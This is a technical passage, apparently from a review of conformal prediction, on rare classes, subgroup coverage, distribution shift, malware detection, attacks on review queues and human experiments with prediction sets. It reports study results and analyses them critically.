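Li and colleagues examined what happens when labelled cases are scarce and the disease outcome is less common than in the training data. They trained two models, one on clinical data and the other on measurements computed from scans, using 420 lung cancer patients, 59.8% of whom died within two years. They then applied both models to the 123 archived patients described earlier, 28 of whom died within two years. As before, the system released a patient only if the prediction set contained "survives" and no other label.

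Since deaths were less common in the second group, the models' predicted risks were probably too high. The researchers corrected this by shifting every patient's log-odds of death by the same amount, so that the average predicted risk matched the observed death rate. The correction, calibration and evaluation all need labels, and using the same patients twice could have made the releases look safer than they were. In each of 200 random splits, the researchers therefore used 31 patients for the correction, another 31 for calibration and the other 61 for evaluation.

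The table shows the average results at α = 0.10.

| Model | Calibration | Review rate | Share of dying patients released | Death rate among released patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical | Pooled, no correction | 100% | 0% | no releases |
| Clinical | Pooled, corrected | 42.5% | 39.0% | 14.8% |
| Clinical | Classwise | 95.6% | 1.7% | 7.6% |
| Scan-based | Pooled, no correction | 47.8% | 41.1% | 16.9% |
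| Scan-based | Pooled, corrected | 47.8% | 41.0% | 16.9% |
| Scan-based | Classwise | 98.0% | 1.9% | 16.8% |

For the clinical model, the correction cut the review rate from 100% to 42.5%, while overall coverage barely moved, from 91.7% to 91.0%. But the system now released 39% of the patients who died within two years. In a typical evaluation group of 61 patients, about 14 died. The system released about 35 of the 61, including about five of the 14 who died.

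These five or so patients account for nearly all the misses. The sets missed the true outcome for 9.0% of patients, and released patients who died made up 8.9% of the group. Coverage among those who died was 61%, not far above the 56% floor. The released patients were only somewhat safer than average, with a death rate of 14.8% compared with 22.8% for the whole archive.

The correction was not the only cause, since it made almost no difference to the scan-based model, which released 41% of dying patients with or without it. More calibration data didn't help the pooled method either. When the researchers varied the calibration set from 20 to 61 patients, the corrected clinical model released between 37% and 42% of dying patients at every size. The shared cut-off met its overall target throughout, but meeting that target did not require protecting the smaller class.

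The correction cannot change the prediction sets under classwise calibration, because it keeps patients in the same order of risk and each class's cut-off moves with the scores. It can change the sets under a shared cut-off, which mixes scores from both classes, because lowering every patient's predicted risk of death lowers the score for "survives" and raises the score for "dies".

Classwise calibration released only 1.7% of dying patients from review, but mostly because it released hardly anyone. In about 77% of splits, the 31 calibration patients included fewer than the nine deaths needed for a finite cut-off, so the system released nobody. If all the releases came from the other 23% of splits, the system released about 19% of patients in those splits and about 7% of those who died. This fits the results with 61 calibration patients, where the review rate was 85% and the system released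 6.6% of dying patients. A hospital with similar patients would need to calibrate on 55 of them to keep the chance of fewer than nine deaths below 10%, and on 72 to keep it below 1%. Even then, many patients would probably still need review, because the clinical model has an AUROC of only 0.689.

Two other methods did not solve the problem. Risk-controlling prediction sets, which limit a chosen error rate directly, sent every patient to review with both models. A method designed for changes in class frequency also sent every patient to review with the clinical model, but with the scan-based model it left 84.5% of dying patients unreviewed.

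Li and colleagues describe their work as an audit of a mechanism, not as clinical validation. They used one small retrospective cohort and excluded 88 of its 211 patients for missing data or incomplete follow-up. The 200 splits reused the same 123 people, and the results varied widely. In the worst 5% of splits, the corrected clinical model released at least 77% of dying patients. The release decision is also somewhat artificial, since no hospital would stop seeing a lung cancer patient because a model predicted two-year survival. I therefore don't expect the 39% to carry over to another hospital. The floor and the minimum of nine deaths are mathematical results, so they apply anywhere with the same α and prevalence.

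### Many rare classes

Classwise calibration becomes impractical when hundreds of classes are rare. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) tested several alternatives on an archive of photographs of 1,081 plant species, with a target of 90% overall coverage. A few species have thousands of training images, while many have only a handful.

| Method | Average set size | Species with coverage below 50% |
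|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 1.57 | 421 |
| Pooled, prevalence-adjusted score | 2.57 | 180 |
| Classwise | 780 | 0 |

Pooled calibration leaves hundreds of species with poor coverage, while classwise calibration produces prediction sets that include most of the catalogue for every photograph. The counts in the last column are rough because 69% of species have fewer than ten test photographs. For example, a species with one test photograph can only have measured coverage of 0% or 100%.

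The prevalence-adjusted score divides the probability of each class by how common the class is. Suppose the classifier gives 60% to a species that makes up 10% of photographs, and 5% to a species that makes up 0.1%. The ratios are 6 and 50, so the rare species enters the set first. If the probabilities are right, no other method with the same average set size has higher coverage when averaged equally across species. The system still uses one cut-off for all species, so the coverage guarantee holds overall but not for any particular species.

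Ding and colleagues also tried mixing the two kinds of cut-off. With 99% weight on the classwise cut-off and 1% on the pooled one, the average set shrank from 780 species to 7.6. It shrank so much because the classifier gives most rare species a probability near zero on almost every photograph. A cut-off of exactly 1 includes all of these species, but lowering it slightly excludes most of them. Mixing lowers the theoretical guarantee of overall coverage from 90% to 80%, although measured coverage stayed close to 90%.

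Clustered calibration, an earlier compromise, puts classes with similar nonconformity scores into clusters and computes one cut-off per cluster, so that classes can share calibration examples. According to *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026), a class with too few examples to join any cluster gets a cut-off computed from all the calibration data. The rarest classes therefore still get the pooled calibration that failed to protect them. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) similarly criticizes clustering for leaving the rarest classes with highly unreliable cut-offs.

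Some rare classes matter more than others, and a system can give them extra weight. Ding and colleagues did this for 33 plant species at risk of extinction. Coverage of these species rose, sets became slightly larger, and coverage of the other species did not noticeably change. A dermatology system could favour melanoma in the same way. If it has enough melanoma images, it could instead give melanoma its own cut-off and let all the other conditions share one, which is simpler and provides a real guarantee. At α = 0.05, this requires at least 19 melanoma images, but not 19 of every other condition.

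### Differences between patient groups

As with rare classes, overall coverage guarantees nothing within a group that makes up 5% of patients if α is 0.05. Groups are easier to protect than classes in one respect, because a hospital usually knows a patient's age or sex in advance and can use a separate cut-off for each group.

Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging*, set a separate cut-off for each of six skin types, using an archive of about 16,500 photographs of 114 skin conditions. At α = 0.10, this reduced their measure of the coverage gap between skin types only from 2.6 to 2.4 percentage points. The corresponding gap in set size rose from 3.5 conditions to 9.7. Sets were larger for the lightest and darkest skin. The darkest type made up only about 4% of the images, which may be part of the reason.

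In this test, separate cut-offs improved coverage only a little, because the gap was small to begin with, and they made set sizes less equal. The sets would also have been a poor basis for releasing photographs without review. According to the researchers' chart, at most about 20% of photographs of non-malignant conditions got a set that excluded all 11 malignant ones. Unequal set sizes matter if people rely on the sets, and *Beyond Procedure* (2026) cites randomised trials in which equalising coverage led to unequal results for the people affected.

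Coverage gaps are much larger in other data. In *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026) grouped archived hospital records by race, gender and insurance status. Calibrating all groups together gave 90.8% coverage overall, but coverage within groups differed from the 90% target by 27.1 points on average. A group can exceed that target by at most 10 points, so some groups must have been far below it.

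I am a little wary of the 27.1 figure because overall coverage varied between runs with a standard deviation of more than 10 points, far more than it should with a large calibration set. Using separate cut-offs for every combination of attributes should have given each combination about 90% coverage or more, but the average deviation was still 19.7 points. Very small test groups could explain this, since a group with one test patient deviates from 90% by 18 points on average even when its true coverage is exactly 90%. The separate cut-offs also raised the average set size from 1.23 to 2.80, which would leave a reviewer with almost no information.

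Zhong and colleagues propose a method that requires no group labels. It learns a few typical patterns of nonconformity scores and estimates which mixture of them fits each patient. It then converts the patient's score into a percentile among similar patients and applies one cut-off to the percentiles. On the hospital records, the average deviation fell to 0.8 points with an average set size of 1.11. On a dataset of nursery school applications, it fell only from 20.4 to 11.8 points. The method guarantees overall coverage, but its protection of any group depends on how well it has learned the patterns.

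Some fairness studies do not report coverage by group. In *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti (2025) built prediction sets with an 80% coverage target for archived images of eight kinds of skin lesion. Most sets held one or two labels for both sexes and across age groups. The true class was among the two most likely labels in the set for 80–100% of images in each class, whatever the patient's age or sex. This is encouraging, but a 20-point range leaves room for large differences, and accuracy within the top two labels does not measure coverage.

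Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested a collection of images from Asian patients, where the corresponding range was roughly 70–90%. That collection has 12 classes instead of eight and no data on age or sex, and the researchers trained a separate classifier for it. We therefore can't tell from the lower range whether the method works less well for Asian patients.

Equal coverage between broad groups can also hide differences within them. Suppose women and men are each split evenly between younger and older people. If coverage is 98% for younger women and 82% for older women, with the opposite pattern for men, a check by sex alone shows 90% for both. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adjusting the scores to narrow such gaps while keeping the guarantee for each broad group.

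Gao and colleagues point out that comparisons of set size can mislead in a similar way, and so can comparisons of review rates. Suppose a system reviews 12% of women and 10% of men at a screening clinic, and 52% of women and 50% of men at a cancer clinic. Women have the higher rate at both clinics. But if 80% of the women and 20% of the men attend the screening clinic, the overall review rate is 20% for women and 42% for men.

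Calibrating by group doesn't protect the diseased patients within each group, who may be as rare there as in the whole population. Protecting them requires a separate cut-off for each combination of group and class. With two sexes, three age bands and α = 0.05, a hospital needs at least 19 diseased patients in each of six groups, or 114 in total. If the groups are equal in size and prevalence is 2%, the hospital would have to label about 5,700 patients to find that many. At α = 0.01, it would have to label about 29,700.

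## What happens when inputs change after calibration?

The coverage guarantee assumes that a new input's true-class score is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. A new scanner, hospital or patient population can change those odds. Suppose 10% of a hospital's calibration scans score above the cut-off, but a new scanner produces grainier images and 25% of them score above it. Coverage then drops from 90% to 75%. The hospital cannot measure the drop until someone labels the new scans.

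Reviewers notice the problem if the classifier becomes less sure of its answers, because more sets hold several classes or none, which gives them more inputs to review. A classifier that becomes confidently wrong doesn't create this extra work, so its errors can go unnoticed. For example, a diseased patient's scan might get a 0.90 probability of disease on the old scanner but a 0.97 probability of "healthy" on the new one. The new scan's set then contains only "healthy", so the hospital releases the patient without review.

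Chutani and Yalavarthy (2026), in *Noise-aware dynamic convolution for improved generalizability of retinal disease diagnosis*, found this kind of silent failure in archived retinal scans. They trained networks on scans from several centres and tested them on scans from a hospital in Tehran that used the same make of scanner. With ResNet18, a standard image network, and a 95% coverage target, only 79.7% of the prediction sets for the new hospital contained the correct class, yet 95.4% of the sets still held exactly one class. These figures imply that between 16% and 21% of the single-class sets were wrong, compared with at most about 5% if coverage had been 95%.

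The researchers calibrated each class separately, so a change in how common the diseases were cannot explain the loss. Scans of the same disease must have differed in a way that affected the network's output.

### The prostate biopsy study

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) ran an early large test of prediction sets on inputs that changed after calibration. Their system detects and grades cancer in digitised prostate biopsies. They trained it on 6,951 biopsies from a screening trial in Stockholm and calibrated it on another 837 from the same trial, with a separate cut-off for each class. They tested it retrospectively on a further 3,059 biopsies.

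The first 794 test biopsies came from the same laboratory and scanners as the training data. At α = 0.001, or 99.9% confidence, the system flagged 175 of them (22%), each with both "benign" and "cancer" in its prediction set. It misclassified one of the other 619, calling a cancer benign. Without prediction sets, the system made 14 errors. A pathologist would review about 13 biopsies for each mistake avoided.

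The calibration set was too small to guarantee 99.9% coverage. At α = 0.001, a finite cut-off requires at least 999 calibration examples per class, but there were only 471 benign biopsies and 366 with cancer. With so few, the standard formula would have put both classes in every prediction set. The researchers' p-values appear to leave the new biopsy out of the count, so a class is excluded when the biopsy's score for it is worse than every calibration score for that class. The true class is excluded this way with a probability of at most 1/472 (about 0.2%) for benign biopsies and 1/367 (about 0.3%) for cancers. The one miss among 354 cancers is consistent with this weaker guarantee.

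Grading was much harder than detection. The researchers chose 67% confidence because two-thirds agreement counts as a consensus among experts. At that level, 49% of cancers got a single correct grade, 20% got several grades, 28% got a set without the correct grade, and 3% got an empty set. The researchers also tested 87 biopsies that 23 specialists had graded independently. The sets included 65% of the specialists' individual grades at 67% confidence and 83% at 80% confidence, so they roughly reflected how much the experts disagreed.

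To isolate the effect of the scanner, Olsson and colleagues used 449 slides scanned on two machines. When they trained the system on images from one machine and tested it on images from the other, it missed more often than α allowed at every setting. Coverage held when both sets of images came from the same machine. It also failed on 330 slides from another laboratory in Stockholm and on 1,220 from a hospital in Stavanger, Norway.

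The researchers then estimated how many biopsies they would need to detect each change. They drew repeated samples and compared them with the calibration set using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. They needed 49 for the new scanner, 10 for the Stockholm laboratory and 12 for Stavanger. A hospital could easily run such a check before it starts using a system. But a different mix of patients might also trigger the test. About 71% of the Stavanger biopsies were benign, compared with 56% of the calibration set. The same-machine comparison rules out patient mix as the explanation for the scanner result, but patient mix may have contributed to the other two.

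The last test used 179 biopsies with unusual tissue, such as harmless growths that resemble cancer and rare forms of cancer. Using prediction sets reduced the system's errors from 44 to three, with 143 biopsies (80%) flagged for human review. The three errors were among the 36 unflagged biopsies, an error rate of 8.3%. That is about 50 times the 0.16% rate for unflagged biopsies of ordinary tissue.

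### Later external tests

Newer prostate models may depend less on the scanner. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) compared the grades three models gave the same slides when they were scanned on three different scanners. Agreement ranged from 0.905 to 0.956, where 1 is perfect, and most differences were by one grade. The study compared only single grades, so it does not show whether a conformal cut-off set on one scanner would work on another.

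Tests of prediction sets in other diseases have mostly found lower coverage at new sites. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* calibrated prediction sets on eye photographs from one Indian hospital and tested them on 455 from another Indian clinic. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied a pancreatic cancer classifier to a different group of patients. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI* switched a skin-lesion system from dermatoscope (magnifying skin camera) images to smartphone photographs. All three studies are retrospective.

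| Task | Target | Coverage after the change | Sets after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal disease, ResNet18 | 95% | 79.7% | 95.4% singletons |
| Diabetic retinopathy, score 1 − p | 90% | 65.7% | 1.39 grades on average |
| Pancreatic cancer subtype | 95% | 84.7% | nearly all singletons |
| Skin lesions | 90% | 84.2% | 26% singletons |

The skin-lesion system failed most visibly. Its share of singletons fell from 51% to 26%, so a clinic would have had many more cases to review. The error rate on the cases it still decided on its own rose from 2.1% to 7.0%.

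In the eye photographs, coverage for severe disease was only 30%. Severe cases made up about 5% of the training images and 18% of the images from the new clinic. A different score, which requires each set to be an unbroken range of grades, raised coverage for severe disease to 71%. A range that starts near the predicted grade often includes neighbouring grades, and the average set size rose from 1.39 to 1.87 grades. This kind of failure may not show in overall coverage. With another network, a 95% target and adaptive prediction sets, coverage was 90.7% overall but 75.0% for severe disease.

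Some input changes have little effect on coverage. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that coverage held on four benchmarks with changed inputs, including toxic comments about different demographic groups and product reviews by new users. It attributes this to models that do not rely heavily on a few features. When Chutani and Yalavarthy trained on retinal scans from several makes of scanner and tested on the multi-centre collection, coverage stayed between 95% and 97% for all five networks. Their worst results came from a hospital with a familiar scanner, so a change of scanner is a poor predictor of failure on its own.

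A change that affects only some inputs is harder to spot. Suppose a second scanner handles 10% of a hospital's scans. If coverage is 70% on those scans and 91% on the old scanner's, overall coverage is still 88.9%. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar pattern when 10% of its test photographs were corrupted. Ordinary conformal prediction met its 90% target overall but covered too few of the images on which the classifier was unreliable.

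### Does an empty set mean an unfamiliar input?

Olsson and colleagues write that an empty set typically means the input was very different from the training data. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) also treats an empty set as a sign of an unfamiliar input. But none of the 179 unusual biopsies got an empty set. With such a strict α, all 143 flagged biopsies got a set containing both classes.

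With the score 1 − p, an even split between two familiar classes can also give an empty set, and an unfamiliar input can get a confident singleton. The probabilities must add up to 1, so a two-class classifier cannot give both classes a low probability, however strange the input. If someone uploads a knee X-ray to a chest X-ray classifier, the image might well get a probability of 0.95 for "healthy" and pass without review.

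*Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) tests a classifier on both familiar types of input and types absent from its training data. The inputs are spectra of short-lived events in the sky, such as exploding stars. At α = 0.10, 77.5% of the unfamiliar spectra still got a prediction set with a single class, compared with 89% of the familiar ones. All the single-class sets for unfamiliar spectra were wrong, because the true type was not among the options.

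At α = 0.20, 40% of the unfamiliar spectra got an empty set, which the paper calls a strong sign that a spectrum belongs to no known class. How strong it is depends on how many familiar spectra also get empty sets, which could be up to about 20% at this α. If 15% of familiar spectra get empty sets and one spectrum in 20 is unfamiliar, then among 1,000 spectra, about 20 unfamiliar and 143 familiar ones would get empty sets. Only about one empty set in eight would then come from an unfamiliar spectrum.

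An empty set is more informative if the score measures similarity to each class separately. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) describes a method that compares an input with the training examples of each class and leaves the set empty if the input resembles none of them. For example, if most patients lie within a distance of 3 from others with the same diagnosis, a patient 8 from one class and 9 from the other fits neither, though the score 1 − p might still favour the nearer class.

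Another option is a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs, as in ASTRANet. Such detectors can also fail. In the skin-lesion study, one was poor at distinguishing photographs of conditions outside the study's four classes from photographs of familiar conditions.

### Recalibration on local cases

The most dependable fix is to label a sample of the new inputs and compute a new cut-off. This assumes only that the labelled sample and later inputs from the same site are exchangeable. Mehrtens and colleagues trained tumour classifiers on tissue images from three hospitals and tested them on images from two others. Coverage fell below target at the new hospitals, but recalibrating on 1,000 of their images restored it. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* also used 1,000 external images for calibration. Coverage on another 1,000 was 94.6%, 90.2% and 80.4% for targets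 of 95%, 90% and 80%.

Recalibration does not make the classifier better at telling the classes apart. When Chutani and Yalavarthy recalibrated ResNet18 using labels for 10% of the Tehran patients, coverage rose from 79.7% to 94.7%, but the share of singletons fell from 95.4% to 29.5%. The share of scans that needed review therefore rose from under 5% to about 70%. This network needs about that much review at this hospital to meet a 95% coverage target. A hospital that cannot review that many scans needs a better network.

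The new cut-off is valid only until the inputs change again, and only if the labels used to set it are correct. The head CT triage system discussed earlier was calibrated on labels from radiology reports, and it missed its predictive-value target on expert-labelled scans.

### Weighting the calibration set

Weighting can adapt the cut-off without new labels, but it relies on stronger assumptions. One version handles covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each class for a given input does not. It gives each calibration example with input x the weight

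w(x) = (how common x is now) / (how common x was during calibration)

and then picks the cut-off so that the examples above it carry at most α of the total weight. The exact method also reserves some weight for the new input, much as the ordinary formula uses n + 1.

Suppose a hospital calibrates on 800 younger and 200 older patients. With a cut-off of 0.70, the sets miss 40 of the younger patients (5%) and 60 of the older ones (30%), or 10% overall. At a second hospital, half the patients are older, so the same cut-off would miss 17.5%. To account for the new mix, each younger patient in the calibration set gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each older one 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The missed patients now carry 17.5% of the total weight, so the cut-off has to rise until missed patients carry only 10%.

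Weighting works if older patients at the two hospitals are alike and the calibration data include some patients of every kind the second hospital sees. Age groups are easy to count, but for images someone has to estimate the weights, usually by training a second model to tell old images from new ones. If a new scanner's images are so distinctive that this model is always right, no calibration image resembles them and weighting cannot help. In the pancreatic cancer study, coverage was 84.7% both with and without weights.

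In label shift, the opposite case, classes become more or less common but each class looks the same as before. Mehrtens and colleagues show that this alone can break the coverage guarantee when all classes share a cut-off. If a hospital knows the new class shares, such as from recent patient records, they advise weighting the calibration set to match. Classwise calibration doesn't need this correction because its guarantee applies within each class. But as the lung cancer audit showed, correcting for a changed death rate can preserve overall coverage and still release many of the patients who die.

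If the new class shares are unknown, an algorithm can estimate them from the classifier's predictions. Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues (2026) tried this in *The dashboard says “perfect”* with a classifier that separates harmless network connections from six kinds of attack. They trained the classifier on 2017 traffic and tested it on 2018 traffic. The algorithm estimated that 75–79% of the 2018 traffic was harmless, but the true share was 28.5%. Attackers in the 2018 data used different tools, so the attacks no longer looked the same, which violated the algorithm's main assumption. A hospital would need some labelled cases to discover such an error.

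### Adaptive conformal inference

Adaptive conformal inference keeps adjusting the cut-off as labels arrive. The system starts with its target α and changes its working miss rate after each input:

new rate = old rate + γ × (α − miss),

where "miss" is 1 if the set missed the true class and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the steps. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when one set in ten misses.

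This method does not require exchangeability. For any sequence of T inputs, the average miss rate stays within about 1/(γT) of α, or one percentage point after 10,000 inputs in this example. The guarantee covers only the average over time, so a cautious period before a scanner change can offset a run of misses after it.

The main difficulty is that the system needs the true class of every input, including those nobody reviews. Suppose a hospital has two classes and clinicians label only the scans whose sets contain both. Those sets always include the true class, so the system would record only successes and keep raising its working miss rate. It would flag fewer and fewer scans, even if it was misclassifying many of the unflagged ones. To avoid this, the hospital also has to check a random sample of patients whose scans were not flagged.

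### Monitoring without labels

With classwise calibration and a 90% target, Ahmed and colleagues found that coverage a year later was 15% for their main classifier, 26% when they swapped the two years, and 1.6% for one variant. They also tested several ways to detect a failure before labels arrive. A common method that estimates accuracy from the classifier's confidence gave a perfect score to a model that had missed every attack, because the model had classified every input as harmless with high confidence.

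The share of prediction sets that were empty or contained more than one class was the only measure that gave a correct warning in all 12 trials. It should have been near 10%, but it was between 42% and 97%. The researchers recommend it as the main alarm because it requires no labels or retraining.

The share of inputs flagged does not show whether the remaining answers are reliable. When the classifier moved from 2017 to 2018 traffic, it flagged 84% of connections and was right about 97.9% of the rest. When it moved from 2018 to 2017 traffic, it flagged 54% and was right about only 42.3% of the rest. The flagged sets were also poor shortlists. On the 2018 traffic, only 15% of all prediction sets contained the true class, and the correct single answers account for all of that 15%, so almost none of the flagged sets contained the true class.

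Ahmed and colleagues argue that a classifier's confidence cannot make the review rate misleading as an alarm, but the retinal scans are a counterexample. ResNet18 flagged 4.6% of scans for review at the Tehran hospital, where coverage was 79.7%, and 3.2% in another collection, where coverage was 93.5%. The review rates were similar despite the large difference in coverage. Coverage may therefore have fallen even if the review rate is steady, though a sudden rise is still a good reason to investigate.

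Comparing the distribution of new scores with that of the calibration scores can reveal changes that do not affect the number of flags, but without labels it cannot show whether the classifier got worse or the mix of patients changed. Checking a small random sample of unreviewed inputs gives a more direct estimate of the error rate. If 20% of the system's answers are wrong instead of the expected 5%, a sample of 50 will contain about ten mistakes instead of two or three.

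### Malware detection

The inputs to malware detectors keep changing because attackers rewrite their programs to avoid detection. *Transcending Transcend* (Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2020) presents Transcendent, which uses conformal p-values to decide which predictions to reject. It rejects an app if the p-value of the predicted class, called its credibility, falls below a threshold for that class. When the predicted class has the largest p-value, this is the same as rejecting apps whose prediction sets would be empty at a chosen α. Transcendent sets the thresholds to optimize performance on accepted apps, so it offers no coverage guarantee.

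The researchers trained and calibrated a detector on Android apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. The dataset contained 232,848 harmless apps and 26,387 malicious ones. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of malware found with the share of malware alerts that are correct. Without rejection, the detector became worse than random within a year. Rejecting some apps with either of two versions of Transcendent kept F1 above 0.8 on the accepted apps for two years.

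The system rejected about 26 apps a day, fewer than the 80 that an average company can label, according to an estimate the researchers cite. But that was roughly a fifth of the apps in this sample, and a real app store would have far more to check. The F1 of zero among rejected apps means that the detector would have caught none of the rejected malware. It could still have classified rejected harmless apps correctly, so the researchers are wrong to conclude from that score that it would have misclassified every rejected app.

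Rejecting apps by the detector's probability worked much worse than rejecting them by credibility. For one version, average F1 over the four years was 0.39 with probabilities and 0.76 with credibility. The gap probably comes from differences in the scores or in the search for thresholds, though Barbero and colleagues credit the p-values. A p-value is only a score's rank among calibration examples, so if both rules used the same score and a separate threshold for each class, they could make identical decisions.

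Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested four versions of Transcendent and ten other detectors on apps from 2021 to 2024. Cavallaro also co-wrote the Transcendent paper. They retrained the ten detectors every month on 50 to 400 newly labelled apps and set rejection quotas of the same size. Every method got worse over time. Rejection improved F1 on accepted apps for all four versions of Transcendent, but lowered it for most of the other detectors, which were rejecting the wrong apps.

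One of these detectors, CADE, flags apps far from the typical examples of each class. Its errors were concentrated among apps at ordinary distances, the opposite of the assumption behind its design. Measuring similarity directly can therefore also miss new kinds of input.

Sometimes the detector still ranks files well and only the threshold is out of date. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) found that thresholds set on one collection let through about half the malware in another, although malware still tended to score higher than harmless files. Setting new thresholds on local files would fix most of that. The filter in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) sends doubtful files to an automated test environment. It would send about 0.2% of new files from familiar software tools and about 30% from an unfamiliar one. If people did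 that checking, they would have about 150 times as many files to review when the same number of files came from the unfamiliar tool.

### Deliberate manipulation

One way an attacker who can alter inputs can defeat a review system is to change a malicious file until "harmless" is the only class left in its set, so that no reviewer sees it. If a class needs a probability of at least 0.60 to stay in the set, the attacker has to raise "harmless" to that level, and "malicious" then drops out. The guarantee does not cover this attack, because files tuned against the classifier are not exchangeable with the calibration files.

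An attacker can also overload the reviewers. Suppose a company receives 10,000 files a day, flags 200 and can review 300. If an attacker adds 2,000 files that the classifier cannot label confidently, the daily queue rises to 2,200. Staff then have to leave most flagged files waiting or release them unread, including the one the attacker cares about. The added files are probably easier to make than files that fool the classifier, because they only need to be flagged.

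Robust conformal methods guard against the first attack by raising the cut-off. *Conformal Prediction under Levy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (2025) allows every score to move by up to ε and a share ρ of inputs to change without limit. The method takes the cut-off for coverage 1 − α + ρ instead of 1 − α, then adds ε. Suppose the ordinary cut-off is 0.60 for 90% coverage and 0.75 for 95%. With ρ = 0.05 and ε = 0.05, the robust cut-off for 90% coverage is 0.80, so a class needs a probability of only 0.20 to stay in the set instead of 0.40. If ρ is as large as α, the method lists every class.

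The larger sets require more human review, which makes the second attack easier. Another test used wildlife photographs from new camera locations, which is a natural change rather than an attack. The smallest sets that reached 90% coverage there held about seven of 182 species. Finding the right ε and ρ also required labels from the new locations, which a user would not have in advance.

*Set Valued Predictions For Robust Domain Generalization* (2025) instead proposes two methods that learn from many separate sources, such as patients or locations, and aim to maintain coverage on new ones. Both improved coverage on unseen sources, and one did so with much smaller sets than the robust conformal version. This approach assumes that new sources resemble the old ones, and an attacker has good reason to violate that assumption.

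## Do reviewers decide better when they see the set?

When a system flags an input, it can use the prediction set only to trigger the review, or it can also show the set to the reviewer as a shortlist. With two classes, these designs hardly differ, because a flagged set lists both classes or neither. With more classes, a good shortlist can save the reviewer from considering hundreds of options, but a shortlist that omits the true class can mislead them.

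Most experiments on people and prediction sets test how useful the sets are as advice more than how well they flag inputs for review. They show participants a set for nearly every input, including easy ones that a deployed system would handle alone. The participants in the experiments below were members of the public working online, not professionals working in their own field.

### Sets compared with other advice

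The clearest evidence that sets help comes from the preregistered trial in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*. Each of the 450 participants did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, choosing the emotion in a Reddit comment, or classifying a name in a sentence from Wikipedia. On each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely classes, and 50 saw a conformal set.

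The researchers first measured how often the top three classes included the right one, then chose α to give the conformal sets the same coverage. The two kinds of list therefore differed mainly in length. The conformal sets were shorter on average than the fixed top-three lists and grew when the model's prediction was uncertain.

| | Objects | Emotions | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from top three over no help | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
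| Gain from conformal sets over no help | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Gain from conformal sets over top three | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Average size of conformal sets | 1.68 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| Accuracy of the model alone | 83.3% | 67.2% | 91.1% |

Each gain is the difference in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation among participants. All were statistically significant except the gain of 0.3. On the emotion task, people were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with the top three labels. After registering their plan, the researchers replaced one dataset and changed the statistical test, but the result was similar on all three tasks.

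Reviewers of flagged inputs would probably benefit less. On every task, conformal sets helped people most when the sets held a single class, and a flagging system doesn't send those inputs for review. A follow-up on the emotion task used a less refined method that produced fewer single-class sets and an average of 2.77 classes per set. Accuracy fell to 56.9%, although accuracy at each set size was about the same as before.

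People without help also did worse on inputs with larger sets, so flags based on set size tend to pick out inputs that people find hard too. On the emotion and name tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people with sets. Those averages cover all inputs, so they don't show whether people or the model would be more accurate on the flagged ones. A hospital or company should check this before assuming that review corrects mistakes.

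People classified names much faster with conformal sets than without help, but the difference in speed was not significant on the other two tasks.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas, Hullman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested harder images and much longer lists. They asked 600 people to label 16 ImageNet photographs each, choosing from 1,000 classes. A quarter of the participants had no help, and the others saw the model's top choice, its top ten or a conformal set with a 95% coverage target. Twelve of the 16 photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which the model had not been calibrated for.

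Across all photographs, people were right 41% of the time without help, 63% with the top choice, 64% with the top ten and 66% with conformal sets. The three kinds of advice differed little overall, but by a lot on hard photographs. On hard photographs without added corruption whose sets were relatively small, averaging eight classes, people were right 74.2% of the time with the set, 64.5% with the top ten and 55.6% with the top choice. When the sets averaged about 52 classes, accuracy with the set was only 52.8%.

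The next table covers the hard corrupted photographs, which most resemble flagged inputs. It splits them into two groups by the size of their conformal sets. The sets averaged 30 classes in one group and 91 in the other.

| Display | Sets of about 30: true class shown | Sets of about 30: people right | Sets of about 91: true class shown | Sets of about 91: people right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | – | 23.6% | – | 52.2% |
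| Top choice | 0% | 16.9% | 10% | 40.9% |
| Top ten | 60% | 36.3% | 20% | 30.1% |
| Conformal set | 90% | 45.1% | 90% | 51.1% |

In the first group, the set nearly doubled accuracy compared with no help. In the second, a list of 91 classes made almost no difference. People could identify about half of the second group's photographs on their own, but showing them the top ten classes, which usually left out the true one, cut their accuracy by 22 points.

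Each group had only ten photographs, so the exact figures depend heavily on which ones the researchers picked. Their selection also kept the sets' coverage at 90% despite the corruption. Zhang and colleagues report coverage nearer 80% in other selections of corrupted photographs, and they don't know whether large sets would still help if coverage fell further.

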